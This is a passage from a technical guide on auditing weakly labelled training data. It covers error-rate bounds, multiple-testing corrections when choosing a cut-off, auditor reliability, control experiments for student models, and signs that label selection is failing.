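If r is the error rate in a sample of n labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

r + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ (2n))

where δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate is higher than the bound. With 20 errors in 500 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.0% + 5.5% = 9.5%.

Hoeffding's bound is simple but loose when errors are rare. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on language models that decline to answer when unsure, uses the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. This is the highest error rate at which the probability of seeing as few errors as observed, or fewer, is still δ. Most statistics packages can calculate it.

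| Errors in 500 labels | Observed error rate | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 33 (typical of the good case) | 6.6% | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| 125 (typical of the bad case) | 25.0% | 30.5% | 28.4% |

Estimating recall requires a second sample, from the 4,000 rejected examples. About 35% of the rejected labels are correct in the good case and about 63% in the bad case. Across all 4,000, that means roughly 1,400 and 2,500 correct labels were discarded, so recall is 80% in the good case and 64% in the bad case. The two samples also make the bad selection easy to recognize, because its selected labels (75% correct) are not much more accurate than its rejected ones (63%).

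The bound does not hold if the auditor keeps checking more labels and stops as soon as the result looks good, because each look is another chance to be misled. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. On 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, its method estimated the error rate to within two percentage points after a median of 603 checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. Part of the reduction came from checking more labels in the groups where errors were hardest to predict, since the method needed 814 checks when labels were chosen at random.

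An overall error rate also doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one class. The 400 wrong labels in the good case could include 54 of the 5,400 labels for a common class (1%) and 346 of the 600 labels for a rare one (58%). In the Kenyan data, wrong labels inflated a measure of species diversity by 65%, partly because some errors, such as labelling cattle as lions, added a rare species that was not there. Counting errors separately for each class label would show this concentration, but a sample of 500 would contain only about 50 labels for the rare class, so the auditor should sample extra labels from that class.

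### Choosing a cut-off with audited labels

Users often want to try several cut-offs and keep the largest set that passes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass in m independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^m, which is 64% for 20 tests at δ = 0.05. Tests of different cut-offs on the same audited labels are not independent, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

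The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of cut-offs. It can be too strict, as *Trust Functions* shows with chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used 3,000 labelled puzzles and δ = 0.1 to look for the largest set with at most 10% wrong labels. Without a correction, they found a cut-off that kept 16.1% of a separate pool, and fewer than 10% of the kept labels were wrong. When they corrected for 3,000 possible cut-offs, the lowest bound on the error rate was 15.1%, so no cut-off passed.

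They suggest either testing only about 100 cut-offs or choosing the cut-off on one part of the labelled data and calculating the bound on the other. Going by their figures, the chosen cut-off kept about 474 of the 3,000 labelled puzzles, with about 24 errors. The next table compares the bounds at that cut-off, using those numbers.

| Procedure | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.0% | 6.6% |
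| Corrected for 3,000 cut-offs | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Corrected for 100 cut-offs | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| Chosen on one half, bound from the other | 12.0% | 7.4% |

With Hoeffding's bound, neither suggestion would have been enough at this cut-off. With the exact bound, both would.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The tester orders the cut-offs before looking at the audited labels, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The risk of passing any cut-off that is too lenient is at most δ, because this can happen only if the first such cut-off in the order passes its test.

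Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of the 10,000 labels at random, and the aim is an error rate of at most 10% with δ = 0.05:

| Labels kept | Audited labels among them | Errors | Exact bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 4 | 4.5% | Pass |
| 4,000 | 400 | 16 | 6.0% | Pass |
| 6,000 | 600 | 40 | 8.6% | Pass |
| 8,000 | 800 | 140 | 19.8% | Fail, so stop |

The user can therefore keep 6,000 labels. A very strict cut-off may keep too few audited labels to pass, even if all of them are correct. The minimum for these targets is 29 audited labels, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a version that skips cut-offs that keep fewer than the minimum.

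The order of the tests matters too. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), the procedure can stop too soon if unreliable settings come early. This could happen with small-loss selection if the student has already learned some of its supervisor's errors. Starting the sequence at several points, with δ divided among them, reduces this risk.

Another option is to limit the wrong labels in the selected set as a share of the whole dataset. That share can only grow as the cut-off becomes more lenient, and *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) proves that no correction for testing multiple cut-offs is then needed. If at most 5% of the 10,000 examples are both selected and wrong, at most 500 selected labels are wrong, which is at most 8.3% of a selected set of 6,000.

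Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, compare each new label's uncertainty score with the scores of labels known to be wrong. They accept a label only if few of the known errors have uncertainty scores as low. On difficult mathematics problems, with a target error rate of 5%, 4.7% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.3% for another method. The student's loss could serve as the score. If many known errors had low losses, the method would accept few labels, which is safer than accepting wrong ones. The guarantee covers the average error rate over repeated uses, so the error rate in a single selected set can exceed the target.

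### When nobody can label reliably

The error rate measured in an audit depends on the auditor's labels being correct. In a two-class task, an auditor who makes random mistakes on 3% of the examples would measure an error rate of about 9% in the good case (true rate 6.7%) and 27% in the bad case (true rate 25%), so the two cases could still be distinguished. It is a more serious problem if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the supervisor. If the auditor accepts half of the supervisor's wrong labels, the measured error rate in the bad case would be only 12.5%.

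Reference answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a chess engine to check selected moves marked as errors in the dataset, and the engine often rated these moves higher than the dataset's own answers. Some tasks allow a similar automatic check, such as running code or verifying a proof.

If people can label only the easier examples, auditing those examples gives little information about the hard ones. The user can then rehearse the whole procedure on a related task with known answers, using the same supervisor, student, warm-up and selection rule. This shows whether the rule can find this supervisor's errors, but it gives no bound for the real task, where the errors may be different.

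The warm-up length is also hard to choose without true labels. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) tracks how much a model's predictions on its training set change from epoch to epoch. The changes are usually smallest just before the model starts to fit many wrong labels, so the method stops training there. If a student learns a systematic error steadily, this minimum may not appear at the right time, so the rehearsal task should also include this rule.

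### Comparing the student with controls

An audit measures the labels, but a clean selected set can still produce a worse student if it leaves out useful examples. A student trained on the selected set should therefore be compared with students trained in the same way on other data:

- **A random subset of the same size** shows whether the selection rule is better than chance.
- **A random subset with the same mix of difficulty** shows how much of the gain comes from choosing easier examples.
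- **All the weak labels** show whether discarding examples was worthwhile. This control needs the same number of updates as well as a run of the same number of epochs, since each epoch has more examples.
- **True labels, where they exist,** show what the remaining errors cost if the inputs are the same 6,000, and provide the ceiling for PGR if they cover all 10,000.

The second control matters because weak labels tend to be more accurate on easy examples. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 examples are easy, with 85% of their labels correct, and the other 4,000 are hard, with 47.5% correct. The selection rule keeps 4,800 easy examples and 1,200 hard ones.

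| Training set | Easy | Hard | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,600 | 2,400 | 70% |
| Random, matched for difficulty | 4,800 | 1,200 | 77.5% |
| Selected, bad case | 4,800 | 1,200 | 75% |
| Selected, good case | 4,800 | 1,200 | 93% |

The bad selection has higher precision than a random subset, but on average its precision is slightly lower than that of random examples of the same difficulty.

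Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran this kind of control on their chess puzzles. They divided the puzzles into bands by difficulty rating and drew randomly from each band to match the proportions in the set chosen by trust score. They report that the labels in this control were about as accurate as in an ordinary random sample, so the control tests the effect of difficulty without that of cleaner labels.

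| Training puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random, matched for difficulty | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Chosen by trust score | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |

Matching the difficulty accounted for about four fifths of the smallest student's gain and a third of the next smallest's. It accounted for none of the gain for the two largest students, since the matched puzzles produced slightly worse results than random ones. An easier training set is therefore not enough to explain the gains of strong students in this task.

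Most datasets have no difficulty ratings. A user could match on topic, length or the supervisor's consistency instead, but not on the student's loss, because the selection rule already depends on it.

Anyone who audits some of the labels should also train a student on those audited labels alone. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested methods for learning from weak labels, mostly produced by simple rules, on eight text datasets. The methods relied on a validation set with true labels to choose their settings. Training on that validation set instead gave better results in almost all cases, and 10 to 20 true labels per class were enough for most of the classification tasks.

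Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that those datasets were too easy. On tasks with 31 and 77 classes, training on true labels alone took more than 1,000 labels to match methods that also used weak labels. On four of six older datasets, fewer than 200 true labels were enough. The students in both studies were small by current standards, and a strong pretrained student may need fewer.

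Small differences between students can be due to chance. An accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of 9.8 points when measured on 100 test questions and 4.4 points on 500, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models. The guide recommends using at least 500 questions to choose a checkpoint.

If both students answer the same questions, a paired test is more sensitive. It uses only the questions that exactly one student gets right. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, only the first student is right on 60 and only the second is right on 35. The difference in accuracy is 2.5 points, but if the students were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the first would happen less than 1% of the time. This test does not measure variation between training runs, so each control should be trained with several random seeds.

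### Signs of failure and how to respond

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The histogram of losses has one peak | The student has not learned the task yet, or has already fitted the wrong labels too | Compare earlier and later checkpoints. If none separates audited errors from correct labels, use another signal |
| Two peers select the same wrong labels | The networks have become alike, or both have learned the supervisor's errors | Return to a checkpoint where they differed, or use a peer with different pretraining or inputs |
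| Label precision falls from epoch to epoch | The student is learning the wrong labels | Go back to the best earlier selection and keep it fixed |
| Hard topics disappear | The rule treats difficulty as error | Set a minimum for each topic, and spend true labels on the topics that are missing |
| The gain depends on a stopping point chosen with true labels | The labels used for stopping account for the gain | Choose the stopping point on one labelled set, test on another, and give every control the same choice |

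A single peak in the loss distribution is a warning but doesn't prove failure, because the losses of correctly and incorrectly labeled examples can overlap and still differ on average. AUROC on audited labels is a better test.

Two good peers should select many of the same correct labels, so only overlap among the wrong labels is a warning sign. If each network keeps 400 of the 3,000 wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, both will keep about 53 of the same ones.

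The same audit sample can track precision during training if it includes rejected examples, which may be selected later. With 500 audited labels from the 6,000 selected examples and 500 from the 4,000 rejected ones, each audited label represents 12 examples in the selected group and 8 in the rejected group. The audited examples should keep their weak labels while the student trains, because correcting them would make their losses unrepresentative.

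The user can check whether hard topics are disappearing by comparing the share of examples kept in each topic or difficulty band. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered olympiad problems with Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, they kept 239 of the 335 easiest problems but only 14 of the 890 hardest. Shi and colleagues found on mathematics problems that strict filtering can make a student worse. But keeping more of the hardest olympiad problems would not have helped much without better labels, because only about a fifth of the 14 labels kept were correct.

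True labels can affect the result even if the student never trains on them. Zhu and colleagues found that their methods barely improved on the weak labels when they chose the settings with a weakly labelled validation set, and that settings chosen this way were no better than random ones. A published gain may therefore disappear for a user who has no true labels.

Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same questions also exaggerates the gain. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this by splitting the questions in half, choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on both. If the gain is clearly larger on the half used for the choice, part of that gain will not carry over to new questions.
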